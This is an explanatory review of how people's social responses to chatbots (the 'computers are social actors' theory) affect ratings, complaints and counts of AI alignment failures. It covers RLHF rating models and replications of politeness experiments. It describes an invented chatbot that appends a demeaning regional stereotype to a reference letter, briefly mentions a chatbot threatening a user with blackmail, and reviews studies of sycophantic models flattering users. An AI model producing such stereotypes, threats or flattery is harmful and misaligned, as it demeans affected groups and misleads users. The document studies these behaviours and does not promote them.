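# How social responses to machines shape what the public counts as an AI alignment failure

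## Social responses to machines and the counting of alignment failures

People often treat conversational computer systems as they would treat another person. They thank the systems, apologise to them and lose patience with them, even though they know the systems aren't people. Researchers have studied these reactions, which they call social responses, since the 1990s. Social responses matter for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions or values, because much of what is known about bias and offensiveness in AI models comes from users' complaints, paid raters' scores and journalists' stories about what the models produce. If these people respond partly to the apparent speaker and not only to the words, their count of failures will also depend partly on who seems to be speaking.

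In an invented case, a man asks a chatbot to help him write a reference for his cleaner and mentions which part of the country she comes from. The draft is fine, but below it the chatbot adds a friendly tip that people from there tend to steal, so he should check the silver before she leaves. The man is furious and complains to the company that runs the chatbot. The company passes the exchange to a rater (or annotator), a person whose job is to judge model outputs, who ticks "harmful". A week later a newspaper prints the exchange and calls it a failure of AI alignment.

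Everyday talk treats four things here as one: the words the model produced, the harm they caused, the offence the man took, and the failure recorded in the complaint, the tick and the headline. Some of these can easily occur without the others. If the man had believed the tip and quietly dismissed the cleaner, the harm would have been much worse, but he would have taken no offence and there would be no record. If he had instead skimmed a sentence that quoted an old prejudice only to reject it, and complained about that, there would have been offence and a record but hardly any harm.

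Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, draw a similar distinction. Speech act theory separates the wording of an utterance from its purpose and its effects. "Can you pass the salt?" is worded as a question, its purpose is to make a request, and its effect may be that someone passes the salt. Corvi and colleagues classify demeaning as a matter of purpose. By their definition, an output is demeaning if it disempowers a social group, or a person as a member of one, by invoking a difference between that group and others, whether or not any reader feels insulted. In their scheme, feeling harmed is one possible effect, along with changed beliefs and the further entrenchment of a social hierarchy. They hold that this entrenchment happens when the system generates the output, so on their account the tip about the silver does some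 harm even if the man shrugs it off. Someone who thinks harm requires an identifiable person who ends up worse off will disagree, but can still accept that the remark was demeaning.

### The terms

From here on, an *alignment failure* means a case in which an AI system acts against what its developers, its users or the people affected could reasonably want of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment as conflict with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. It gives the example of an early chatbot that sent a user threats of blackmail, which no one had intended. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) borrows from the economics of principals (people who delegate a task) and agents (those who carry it out). It holds that misalignment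 arises when someone has mis-specified the system's objectives, or when the humans and the system do not have the same information. Both approaches raise the question of whose wishes count. The definition used here includes the people affected, so the tip would be an alignment failure even if the man in the case had shared the prejudice and welcomed it, because the cleaner could reasonably object.

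"Reasonably" leaves room for argument, and the public may count different cases as failures than experts do. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) asked people to keep diaries of misaligned exchanges with language models, and many recorded cases in which the model had just not met the requirements of the task, which an engineer might well call ordinary error. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) cites earlier work that found that users understand safety standards for language models differently from the people who set them.

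*Model bias* is a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes groups or viewpoints, whether or not anyone notices it. One tip about one region cannot establish bias; someone would have to send the same request many times, changing only the region, and count how often a warning appears for each one. *Offence* is a person's judgment that something said is insulting or demeaning. A courteous model that suggested lower salaries to applicants from one region would be biased but might offend nobody, since each applicant would see only one answer.

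A *social response* is when a person applies to a machine a rule that normally applies to people, such as politeness, often without believing that the machine is a person. *Anthropomorphism* is attributing human traits, intentions or feelings to something that is not human. The man is responding socially if the tip hurts him as the same remark from a dinner guest would, and anthropomorphising if he concludes that the chatbot despises people from that region.

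Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed the best-known theory of social responses, "computers are social actors" (CASA). It holds that people apply social rules to computers automatically. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) distinguished these responses from anthropomorphism, which they defined as a mistaken belief that objects are human. They argued that such beliefs were rare, while social responses were common even among people who thought such responses inappropriate. Later writers use "anthropomorphism" more loosely. In *Building a Stronger CASA*, Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) use it to mean the perception of human traits in an entity. In *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, Lombard and Xu (2021) treat mindless and mindful anthropomorphism as complementary explanations of social responses. If social responses are as automatic as Reeves and Nass supposed,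 a rater's sincere "I know it's only software" is weak evidence that the rater is judging the words alone.

Gambino and colleagues take two conditions for CASA from Nass's own writing. The machine must present enough social cues, and the person must treat it as the source of the message, not merely as a channel for somebody else's. Nobody has established how many cues are enough. Lombard and Xu rank a face or a human-sounding voice above language, which they class as a secondary cue that does not always produce a strong response, though warm, informal or self-referential language has more effect than formal language. CASA may therefore apply to a text-only chatbot with a chatty manner, but not automatically. The second condition is particularly important for complaints. If the man is angry with the engineers who let this through and not with the chatbot, he is responding to people, and CASA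 does not apply.

### How a rater's choice becomes training

A rater's judgment may affect the model as well as the count of failures. In *feedback-based training*, developers use human judgments of outputs to adjust the model. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes in detail.

Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's request. They generate two replies to the same prompt, say the reference without the tip about the silver (reply A) and the reference with it (reply B), and ask a rater which is better. They use many such choices to train a *reward model*, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for each prompt and reply. The original model then generates new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm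 adjusts the original model to make high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. No human needs to look at these replies, because the reward model replaces the rater.

A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model usually connects the rater's choice to the number:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

$r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two replies. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 for reply A gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 about 95 per cent. Training the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

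*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) interprets the score *r* as representing whatever aspects of a reply annotators use to judge it, on the sort of examples the developers sampled. This is more careful than reading *r* as quality or harmlessness. If raters mark down reply B partly because its chummy tone made the insult feel personal, *r* will come to reflect the tone as well as the insult.

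Only the difference between the scores matters, as Lambert points out, and adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. So *r* has no natural zero, and no value of it marks the point at which a reply becomes harmful. A reaction that lowers the rater's opinion of both replies equally, such as irritation at getting household advice from software, also drops out of the comparison. The same irritation does affect the results when raters score replies one at a time, or when one reply provokes it more than the other. When raters give graded judgments, the most common practice is to reduce them to a winner and a loser, so a faint preference and outright revulsion are recorded identically.

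### What goes into a rating

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such data as ground truth: they are judgments that people make under instructions, in a cultural context and short of time, and two reasonable annotators may disagree. A simple sum helps to keep the influences apart:

**rating = content + source effect + elicitation effect + rater's own standard + noise**

*Content* is what the words, in their context, contribute to a judgment, regardless of who or what produced them. The *source effect* is the change in a judgment of the same content caused by the rater's belief about who or what produced it. The *elicitation effect* is the change caused by how, where or by whom the question is asked. For example, raters may answer "Is this harmful?" and "Would you show this to a customer?" differently about the same tip. The *rater's own standard* is how strict or lenient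 a rater is across everything they rate. *Noise* is the remaining variation, such as that caused by slips and passing moods.

On a scale from 0 to 10, the tip about the silver might get a 7: 5 for its content, 1 because it came from a chatbot, 0.5 because the form is headed "Report harmful content", 1 because this rater is strict, and −0.5 because it is late on a Friday. The company sees only the 7, so it can't tell how much each factor contributed.

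Research on hate speech has a published relative of this model. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) introduced a scale that gives a comment's hatefulness and a rater's severity separate numbers, and Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use the same equation:

$$\log \frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log-odds that a rater picks one answer on the form over the answer just below it, such as "strongly agree" over "agree". On the right, *θ* is the hatefulness of the comment, and *δ* is the difficulty of the survey item, since it takes more to agree that a comment calls for genocide than that it is disrespectful. The rater's severity is *α*, though, slightly confusingly, a high value means a rater who is slow to call anything hateful, and *τ* is the threshold between neighbouring answers.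 So *θ* represents content, *α* with its sign reversed represents the rater's own standard, and *δ* and *τ* represent the part of elicitation that comes from the questions and answer options.

An annotator's strictness can be separated from a comment's nastiness because different annotators judged the same comments. The collection behind the scale holds 50,070 social media comments and the judgments of 11,143 annotators, and 70 of the comments have more than 200 annotations each.

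The equation has no term for the source, but people who think about hate speech seem to believe that the source matters. For *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021), researchers interviewed seven colleagues who had experienced online hate speech or worked on it, and drew from the interviews eight facets by which people judge it, including the characteristics of the speaker and the intention of the speech. Their survey items, however, concentrated on the content, the target and the impact. This focus may be acceptable for comments that people post about other people, but it is riskier with a chatbot, since it is unclear who the speaker is and there may be no intention to find.

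Averaging over many raters shrinks noise but does not remove an elicitation effect that all of them share, so the two need to be separated. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe RLHF's implicit assumptions that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when raters disagree. They doubt the first two, arguing that some answers have no opinion behind them and that others depend on the wording of the question or the order of the options. They also note that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The simple sum handles this case badly because one number for strictness cannot represent a difference in what raters are measuring.

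### Too high, too low, or in the wrong order

*Inflation* means that judgments of bias or offence are too high, *deflation* that they are too low, and *distortion* that they rank cases in the wrong order of severity. Each term is meaningful only relative to a stated comparison. In a hypothetical example, one group of raters gives the chatbot's tip an average rating of 5.5, while other groups see the same words with a different attribution. All the groups are equally strict and answer the same question.

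| The same words, presented as coming from | Average rating | The chatbot's 5.5 is |
|---|---|---|
| a person | 6.0 | deflated by 0.5 |
| no stated source | 5.0 | inflated by 0.5 |
| a plainer machine, without name, face or voice | 4.0 | inflated by 1.5 |

The same rating can be too low by one comparison and too high by another. A comparison with a person reflects everything people believe about machines as well as any social response. In a comparison with an unlabelled source, readers may supply a label of their own, so the baseline includes their guesses. A comparison with a plainer machine comes closest to isolating the social response that CASA describes, provided that the experimenter changes only the name, face or voice. Rewriting the tip in a stiffer style would change its content too.

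A source effect is not necessarily a mistake, either. A dinner guest can pass on the slander about the silver to one table, while a popular chatbot can repeat it in thousands of households, so rating the chatbot's version as worse for that reason is a defensible judgment about harm. Calling a rating "inflated against the same words from a person" describes a measured difference, and it takes a further argument to show that the difference is an error.

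So far the source effect has been a fixed amount. If it varies with the content, it can reverse the order of cases. Suppose one reply contains "I wouldn't trust people from there", which would be rated 4 for severity on content alone, and another dryly recommends paying workers from the region less, which would be rated 6. If the first reply's personal manner adds 3 when it comes from a chatbot, and the second gains nothing, the ratings become 7 and 6. This is a distortion relative to the ratings of the same two replies with no stated source. A company that fixes its worst-rated outputs first would then fix the rude remark before the pay advice. Pairwise comparison does not prevent this, because the shift differs between the replies and so does not cancel in the Bradley–Terry formula.

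Small shifts in ratings can produce large shifts in counts. If a company records as a failure anything that scores 6 or more, and 30 of every 100 complaints score between 5 and 6, then a source effect of one extra point adds 30 failures for every 100 complaints, even though the model's output is the same. Public records also depend on somebody noticing an output, objecting to it and knowing where to report it. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) cites the AI Incident Database, which recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56 per cent more than the year before, and passed that total in 2025 before the year ended. More failures, more use of AI or more people willing to file a report would each produce such a rise. Many respondents to the survey in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) wanted users and the public, alongside governments and companies, to draw attention to the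 risks and help to address them, so the public's habits of judgment affect which failures are counted.

Three views differ on how those habits affect the count. The first, which grew out of experiments in which people were polite to computers, is that people react to talking machines as if to people, so a remark from a humanlike chatbot offends where the same remark from a plain tool would not. The second is that people excuse machines for bias. It rests on the "outrage deficit", the finding that people are less morally outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. The third is that offence is evidence of harm whoever or whatever spoke, and that a complaint about a chatbot deserves the same hearing as a complaint about a person.

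## The view that people react to talking machines as if to people, and whether its experiments replicate

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass developed the first of these views at Stanford University, with Youngme Moon and other colleagues. They argued that ordinary manners take little thought. When a stranger holds a door open, most people say thank you before considering whether the stranger deserves it. A cue sets off a social rule, and the person follows it without checking that it fits. A computer presents some of the same cues as a person when it uses words, responds to what someone has just typed and does a job that people used to do, such as teaching. People therefore follow the same rules with the computer, even though they know it has no feelings.

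Reeves and Nass explained this by evolution. According to Heyselaar's (2023) summary in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, they reasoned that until very recently only living things behaved socially, so the brain never developed an automatic way of treating an imitation differently. In their words, "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic". Nass later added that our ancestors benefited from treating anything that might be human as human, because most of their dangers and opportunities came from other people.

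Nass and Moon also had a more modest explanation, which Gambino and colleagues describe. Through repeated experience, people learn scripts, which are stored sequences of behaviour for familiar situations, like ordering a beer. A computer that behaves a little like a person activates a script meant for people. People can learn a new script when their experience changes, whereas an evolved reflex should be as strong now as it was in the 1990s.

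CASA doesn't require anyone to think a computer is a person, so the obvious objection that nobody does is no evidence against it. People in the original experiments firmly denied that they were being polite to a computer. Because the theory predicts such denials, interviews can hardly refute it, and any test of it has to measure behaviour.

A better objection is that people are being polite to the programmer. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested this by giving everyone the same interaction with a computer and telling some of them that they were dealing with the software's programmers. If people already have the programmer in mind when they use a computer, telling them this should make no difference. The two groups responded differently, and did so again in a second study that replaced the programmer with an imagined person elsewhere on the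 network. This is good evidence that people are not simply responding to the machine's makers, though some may still have the makers vaguely in mind.

### The politeness experiment and its relatives

Pupils will give kinder answers about a lesson to the teacher who taught it than to a colleague asking on her behalf. Nass and his team wondered whether people would be kinder to a computer in the same way. They published their result in 1994, and *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) gave a fuller account covering two experiments.

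Heyselaar followed the original scripts closely, so her description shows how the experiment works. It begins with a tutoring session in which the computer presents 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. After each fact, participants indicate how much they already knew about it. The experimenter tells them that the computer is choosing the facts from a pool of 1,000 to suit them. Everyone actually sees the same 20 facts in the same order, and the story is meant to make people feel that they are interacting with the computer and not just reading from it.

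Participants then take a test of 12 multiple-choice questions. The questions have no objectively correct answers, although participants believe they do. As the computer marks the test, it tells every participant that they got the same 8 questions right. It also praises itself, saying that it supplied very useful facts and "performed extremely well", which makes it clear what a polite person should say next.

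Finally, participants rate the tutoring and the scoring on 21 adjectives, such as "helpful", "fair" and "warm". Some answer on the computer that taught them, and others on an identical computer in the next room. Both groups answer the same questions, so if the ratings are kinder on the computer that did the teaching, the difference must be an elicitation effect, caused by which computer they used to answer.

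The designers deliberately avoided making the computer seem human. It had no face or voice, called itself "this computer" and never "I", and expressed no emotions. The participants were Stanford undergraduates who used computers every day. Even so, the average rating was 5.6 when the same computer asked for it and 4.5 when the other one did. Ratings given on the same computer also varied less from person to person. Nass's team took this as a sign of white lies, reasoning that honest opinions differ more than polite ones. A third group, which answered on paper, was also less positive than the group that answered on the original computer.

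Related experiments tested other social rules. People told they were on a team with a computer rated it more favourably than people who weren't. People liked a computer that flattered them, and responded to the flattery as warmly as to sincere praise. They rated a machine with a woman's voice as more expert on love and relationships, and one with a man's voice as more knowledgeable about computers. In America, users gave more help to a computer that had helped them than to a different one.

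### From politeness to offence

If all of this is right, the man who asked for help with his cleaner's reference reads a friendly sentence that seems to come from somebody, so he applies the rules he uses with people, including those for recognizing an insult. He hears contempt and gets angry without first working out whether a language model can despise people from her part of the country. He might have just rolled his eyes if the same sentence had appeared in a list of search results. Part of his complaint would therefore be about the chatbot's manner.

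This inference is plausible, but the experiments don't provide enough evidence for it because they mostly concern the pleasant side of social life. The closest any of them comes to testing an insult is one with a telephone system that misheard its callers. People viewed the system more negatively, and it was less effective, when it blamed the caller than when it politely blamed something like noise on the line. This suggests that people mind rudeness in a machine. But a system that blames users for its own mistakes is also a worse product, and people could dislike it for that reason without feeling insulted.

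In the most famous result, however, people rated the computer more kindly when the computer itself asked for the ratings. CASA would predict that the man would give a milder answer if the chatbot asked what he thought of its reply than he would give on the company's complaint form, which matters for anyone who collects ratings inside a chat. The findings on teams, flattery and returned favours also suggest that people would be lenient. By the rules of ordinary social life, a chatbot that has just written a decent reference, complimented the man on his thoughtfulness and talked about what "we" might add has earned some forgiveness for a clumsy remark.

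CASA alone therefore doesn't predict inflation. Taken literally, it means that people treat a machine as they would treat a person, so the chatbot's tip about the silver should offend exactly as much as the same tip from a dinner guest. CASA predicts greater offence only in comparison with a machine that gives fewer social cues, and even then only if the rules about insults outweigh the rules about being polite to whoever is asking.

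Even if people treat a machine as a speaker, that doesn't determine what kind of speaker they take it to be. People routinely excuse rude remarks from toddlers, or from someone with a poor grasp of the language, and they enjoy insults from friends. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, point out that Amazon's websites in several European countries offer free add-ons that make the voice assistant Alexa insult, tease or "roast" its owner. Someone who installs one of these isn't offended by the insults, but is certainly responding to Alexa socially, since an insult that came from nobody wouldn't be funny.

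The replications matter for errors in both directions. If the politeness effect is real and large, people may be going easy on chatbots that ask for feedback, and so reporting too few failures. If the effect has disappeared, we lose that reason to expect underreporting, along with the best-known support for the idea that people hear machines as speakers.

### The replications

A direct replication came almost three decades after the first publication. Heyselaar ran it at Radboud University in the Netherlands in 2022 with 132 participants, of whom 74 answered on the same computer and 58 on a different one. The average rating was 5.7 in both groups. Ratings also varied between people by about the same amount in each group, so the earlier sign of white lies was absent too.

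The standard way to compare such results is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Heyselaar's *d* was −0.03, practically nothing. How much uncertainty surrounds it depends mainly on the sizes of the groups:

$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{74} + \frac{1}{58}} \approx 0.175$$

The 95 per cent confidence interval for Heyselaar's estimate, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about −0.37 to 0.31. The published statistics of the 1994 experiment imply a *d* of about 1.6. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the same-computer group would give a kinder rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 87 times in 100. At 0.31, the top of Heyselaar's interval, this would happen about 59 times in 100, where 50 means no difference.

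Her result therefore rules out an effect close to the original in size, at least for students at a desktop computer in 2022. It also rules out a *d* of 0.5, which psychologists conventionally call medium, but not a small effect. If the true *d* were 0.3, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it more than half the time.

Other researchers had already tried the same idea with other devices:

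| What people rated | Participants | Who or what asked for the rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer, original experiment | 10 per group | The same computer or another one | 5.6 against 4.5 |
| Desktop computer, Heyselaar | 132 | The same computer or another one | 5.7 against 5.7 |
| MAX, a life-sized animated man | 63 | MAX himself, or a questionnaire inside or outside the room | Kinder to MAX on one scale of four (*d* = 0.66) |
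| Computers and websites | 72 | Different computers and different websites | No difference by computer; some difference by website (*d* = 0.49) |
| Smartphone | 108 | The same phone, another phone or the participant's own | No difference between the same phone and another; less kind on their own (*d* = 0.57) |
| Humanoid robot | 107 | The same robot, another robot or a tablet | No significant difference |

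The robot experiment used a machine that gives off far more social cues than a desktop computer. At the Bundeswehr University Munich in 2017 and 2018, students sat less than a metre from Pepper, a humanoid robot with a moving head and arms. For a minute and a half, Pepper asked about pets and favourite colours and said it planned to paint the laboratory's bare walls glitter-pink. A hidden operator controlled it throughout. Then either Pepper, a smaller robot called NAO or a tablet computer read out questions about how likeable Pepper was and how good the conversation had been.

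If more social cues make people politer, they should have rated Pepper highest when Pepper itself asked for the ratings. On a five-point scale, its likeability averaged 3.05 when Pepper asked, 2.78 when NAO asked and 3.09 when the tablet asked. The tablet result is a serious problem for CASA, because people should have been frankest with the tablet. The comparison with NAO is less clear. The difference was in the direction CASA predicts (*d* = 0.41), but the interval ran from −0.07 to 0.88, so the effect could be anything from zero to large.

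The three cleanest comparisons (same desktop against different desktop, same phone against different phone, and Pepper against NAO) give an average *d* of roughly 0.1 when more precise results get more weight, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.15 to 0.35. The devices are too different for this to be a precise estimate, and it uses the one of Pepper's two measures that is more favourable to the politeness effect. Still, it suggests that little or nothing may remain of that effect.

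The "CASA, WASA" experiment in the fourth row takes its name from the proposal that *websites* are social actors too. It found no politeness towards particular computers, but ratings did depend on the website. The evidence is weak, because the experiment had only 72 people in four groups and its interval runs from 0.02 to 0.96. Still, it raises a doubt about how far the desktop replications apply to chatbots. Someone who talks to ChatGPT on a laptop and later on a phone presumably thinks it is the same ChatGPT. If the social actor is the named character and not the hardware, then moving people to an identical machine next door is the wrong way to test whether they are polite to that character.

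In CASA's favour, Gambino and colleagues list successful studies of mobile phones, in-car voices, persuasive robots and chatbots to which people disclosed their feelings. Most of these tested social rules other than politeness, on other devices, so they support the general idea but not the politeness result. Gambino and colleagues can also be generous in what they count as support. They include the experiment with MAX, though MAX's questioning made a difference on only one of four scales, and testing four gives a fair chance of finding one difference by luck. Survey researchers added pictures, voices and other human touches to two web questionnaires and a telephone survey, each with more than 1,000 respondents, to see whether people would give more flattering accounts of themselves. They found only one significant effect across the three, and it was tiny.

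### Why the effect might have gone

The most mundane explanation is that the effect was never so large. With ten people per group, a difference is statistically significant only if *d* is at least about 0.94. If the true effect were 0.3, only about one experiment of that size in ten would reach significance, and any that did would report an effect at least three times too large. Journals prefer positive results, and nobody knows how many similar experiments from that period were never published. Nass's team did find the effect in two experiments, which makes pure luck less likely but does little to show that the reported size was right.

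Heyselaar prefers another explanation, that CASA applies only to technology that is still new. Her participants had grown up with computers. The students of the early 1990s used computers every day, but mostly for e-mail and word processing, and few people had the internet at home. A computer that taught them and praised its own performance was new to them. She explains earlier results the same way. People responded socially to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not to a text-based chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021.

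The sorting looks rather convenient, since it is hard to see why a chatbot was already familiar in 2003 while a robot was still new in 2016. The Munich result is a bigger problem. Only 5 of the 107 students had ever taken part in an experiment with a robot, so Pepper was very new to them, yet they showed no clear politeness towards it.

In *One size fits all?*, Nientimp, Müller and colleagues (2026) report another result that is hard to explain. They sent a small toy-like robot called Cozmo home for three days with 32 people, none of whom had met a social robot before. Before and after, the participants played a game in which they chose one of three objects, say two blue pens and a black one, knowing that Cozmo would choose next. Taking a blue pen is considerate because it leaves Cozmo a choice of colour. By the third day people saw Cozmo as more humanlike than on the first, but they weren't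 any more considerate towards it. Novelty alone doesn't easily explain the growing impression of humanness, because an effect of novelty should fade with use.

The novelty explanation also has a logical problem. If people are charmed by anything new, they should rate a new computer highly whether that computer or the one next door asks for the rating. Novelty can explain the original difference between the two ratings only if it made people treat the first computer as if it had feelings they could hurt. Gambino and colleagues offer a version that handles this problem better. They suggest that long experience has given people scripts for dealing with machines in particular, which they follow just as mindlessly as they once followed the scripts for people. This fits the failed replications, and it fits the learned version of CASA much better than the evolutionary one. But until somebody describes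 these new scripts in advance, almost any result could be taken as support for them.

Heyselaar raises a third possibility against her own conclusion. People now assume that computers share data, so her participants may have been polite to both computers because they thought the first would receive what they told the second. The averages fit this explanation well. If people had stopped being polite, the rating given on the same computer would probably have fallen from 5.6 towards the franker 4.5. Instead it held steady, and the rating given on the different computer rose to 5.7. This comparison is not strong evidence, because the two groups of students lived on different continents three decades apart and may have liked the tutoring to different degrees.

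The original experiment included a group that answered on paper, so that no computer received their answers. Heyselaar left this group out because changing from screen to paper might alter the answers for other reasons. That is a reasonable concern, but without the group her experiment can't show whether participants were polite to both computers or frank with both. If they had been much harsher on paper, they were probably being polite to both computers; if not, they were probably being frank with both. Telling one group that the second computer was offline would be a good way to find out.

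### Do the rules apply to current chatbots?

Neither side can assume that the desktop results extend to systems like ChatGPT. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the CASA experiments typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, whereas chatbots now adapt to their users and remember them. Heyselaar warns that social responses to chatbots may fade within a generation. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (Petrasch and Jucks, 2026), however, concludes from her work that CASA should apply to chatbots for now, because they are still emerging.

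Nass also listed cues that he thought would trigger social responses, including language, a voice, displays of emotion, attention to the user, unpredictability and a role that people normally fill. A chatbot with a voice has nearly all of these, whereas a desktop tutor in the 1990s had two or three. If Nass was right about the cues, CASA should apply to chatbots better than to any earlier machine.

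*A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) is a large modern counterpart to one of the old findings. The researchers had 1,060 American adults hold five short text conversations each with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5, and told everyone from the start that the partner was an AI. They also gave the model a brief hidden instruction to come across as anything from "very masculine" to "very feminine". Participants' ratings moved in the intended direction, though less far than the labels implied, and models told to be neither came across as slightly masculine. Participants pointed to words like "sweetie", bluntness, and a knowledge of martial arts that sounded "like my husband or brother".

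People can read a gender into plain text from something they know has none. This doesn't establish that they do so automatically, because the researchers asked them to. Some participants also noticed their own stereotypes, so they were hardly responding mindlessly. One took an interest in football as masculine, then remembered that she was a woman who had watched a game the day before. The original voice experiment was a stronger test because participants were asked about expertise, and the stereotype appeared in their answers without prompting.

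The evidence on politeness is less favourable to CASA. *Mind your manners* (Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,684 people, whose politeness towards a conversational AI declined as they worked with it and recovered briefly at the start of a second task. The decline was faster than in a set of conversations between humans, but a humanlike picture beside the AI's messages slowed it. These results support a position between the view that people treat chatbots as people and the view that they treat them as tools, since people start out polite to a chatbot but become less so.

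*Mind the Gap* (2025) found that users' messages to a language-model assistant were shorter, blunter and less formal than messages to human agents, but contained about as much emotion. In *Talking Past the Machine*, Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026) measured how closely each message resembled the one before it in vocabulary, style and mood, across nearly 16,000 conversations with ChatGPT and nearly 11,000 between people. When one person softened a statement with a word such as "perhaps" or "please", the other's reply tended to be more similar, whereas users' replies tended to be less similar when ChatGPT did so. People therefore seem to follow a different script with ChatGPT, as Gambino and colleagues would expect. However, the ChatGPT users were mostly giving it tasks, while the people in the other set were chatting as equals about articles they had been given. The researchers adjusted for changes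 of topic and length, but this difference in roles could also explain the result.

The effect of flattery seems to have held up best. Researchers now study it as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users and tell them what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality than others, both in imagined situations and in live conversations. They also rated the sycophantic model higher on integrity. This is the most direct sign that a chatbot can earn goodwill that might later soften a complaint, although the study gave participants nothing to complain about.

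But the effect has limits that the 1990s experiment didn't show. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) showed people replies ranging from critical to grossly flattering. Trust rose as the replies became neutral or mildly supportive and fell once the flattery became obvious. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people gave a deliberately objective chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respect and an extremely sycophantic one 4.47, yet the sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary chatbot. Perhaps ordinary chatbots already flatter people as much as they will tolerate. People can also enjoy being told they are right without treating the source as a person, as they can when reading a horoscope.

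Petrasch and Jucks tested whether people expect a chatbot to understand what they mean. In one scenario, a student called Hannah asks ChatGPT's voice mode whether the cafeteria is open, finds the doors locked, and says "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria". The chatbot has no way of knowing about the doors, but the 327 German-speaking students in the study tended to expect it to notice the sarcasm, and even to apologise. People also overestimate how obvious their meaning is to each other, so this is a social response in the broad sense. About two-thirds of the students had a lot of experience with chatbots, so the response doesn't depend on chatbots being unfamiliar. But the experiment had no human listener for comparison, and people may make this mistake with any listener.

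These studies show that people bring social habits to chatbots and that some of those habits weaken, but they do not settle whether CASA holds for current chatbots. None of them repeats the politeness experiment with a chatbot that teaches people, praises itself, and then asks some of them to rate it while others give their ratings elsewhere.

### When the machine is unpleasant

Inferring that people take offence at machines as they do at people requires a different kind of experiment, in which participants receive the same treatment and only the label changes from "human" to "computer". The classic experiments often lacked a human condition. They showed that people were nicer to one computer than to another, but people might be much nicer still to a person.

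*Media Inequality in Conversation* (Shechtman and Horowitz, 2003) compared how people talk to a computer with how they talk to what they believe is a person. In the study, 130 students discussed by text which items to save after a plane crash in the desert. The partner was always a script, sometimes polite and sometimes bossy, but half of the students believed it was another student next door. Those students wrote more, and they made an average of 11.9 remarks about the relationship rather than the task, such as compliments, agreement, personal confessions and hostile comments, compared with 2.8 in the other group. Both groups rated the partner as equally expert.

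This is almost the reverse of what Nass found, which was that participants treated computers socially while denying that they did. Here people rated the computer and the "human" equally but behaved quite differently towards them. CASA's defenders can reply that 2.8 is still more than zero, and that people don't compliment calculators. That's fair, but it supports a much weaker claim than that people treat computers like people.

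*Social reactions toward people vs. computers* (Aharoni and Fridlund, 2007) tested a situation closer to offence, in which an interviewer rejected some participants. Forty students took a mock job interview in which the same distorted recording of a man's voice asked ten questions. Half believed the interviewer was a live human, and half believed it was an intelligent program. Those who believed it was human smiled more and did more to fill awkward silences. The interviewer then accepted or rejected each student. Rejection made students less enthusiastic and made them like the interviewer less, with no detectable difference between the two groups.

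That seems to be only weak support for the offence inference, that people take offence at a snub whether a person or a machine delivers it, because each combination of label and verdict had only about ten people, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. The rejections also caused little anger, probably because the job was imaginary. On a scale from 1 to 7, anger after a rejection averaged 1.9 with the human label and 1.3 with the computer label.

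The closest test with a current system is a bachelor's thesis, Ludlage's *Does it matter who is rude?* (2026). She had 104 people chat for four minutes with GPT-5-mini, which she had instructed to be either friendly or rude (dismissive and argumentative). She told half of them that they were talking to another participant. Rudeness clearly made people feel worse, including more irritated and angry. It made no significant difference whether they thought the rude partner was a person or a chatbot.

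The question is well chosen, and the result is what CASA (Computers Are Social Actors) would predict. But with about 50 people per label, a difference of a third of a standard deviation could easily have gone undetected. Participants also didn't read the same words, because the model wrote new text in every conversation and had separate instructions for each of the four conditions. Feeling irritated after a chat is also different from judging a remark to be demeaning. The instructions ruled out slurs and hateful content, which excluded most of what an alignment complaint would be about.

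Still, in the interview, the desert discussion and the comparison in *Mind the Gap*, people seem to put on less of a performance for a machine, with fewer smiles, fewer compliments and blunter messages, while what they feel, or at least what they express and report feeling, changes less. If this pattern holds, politeness is the part of CASA with the weakest support now, and the part that the offence inference needs may be better supported. The man would then be about as hurt by the chatbot's tip as by a dinner guest's, but would reply less tactfully to the chatbot.

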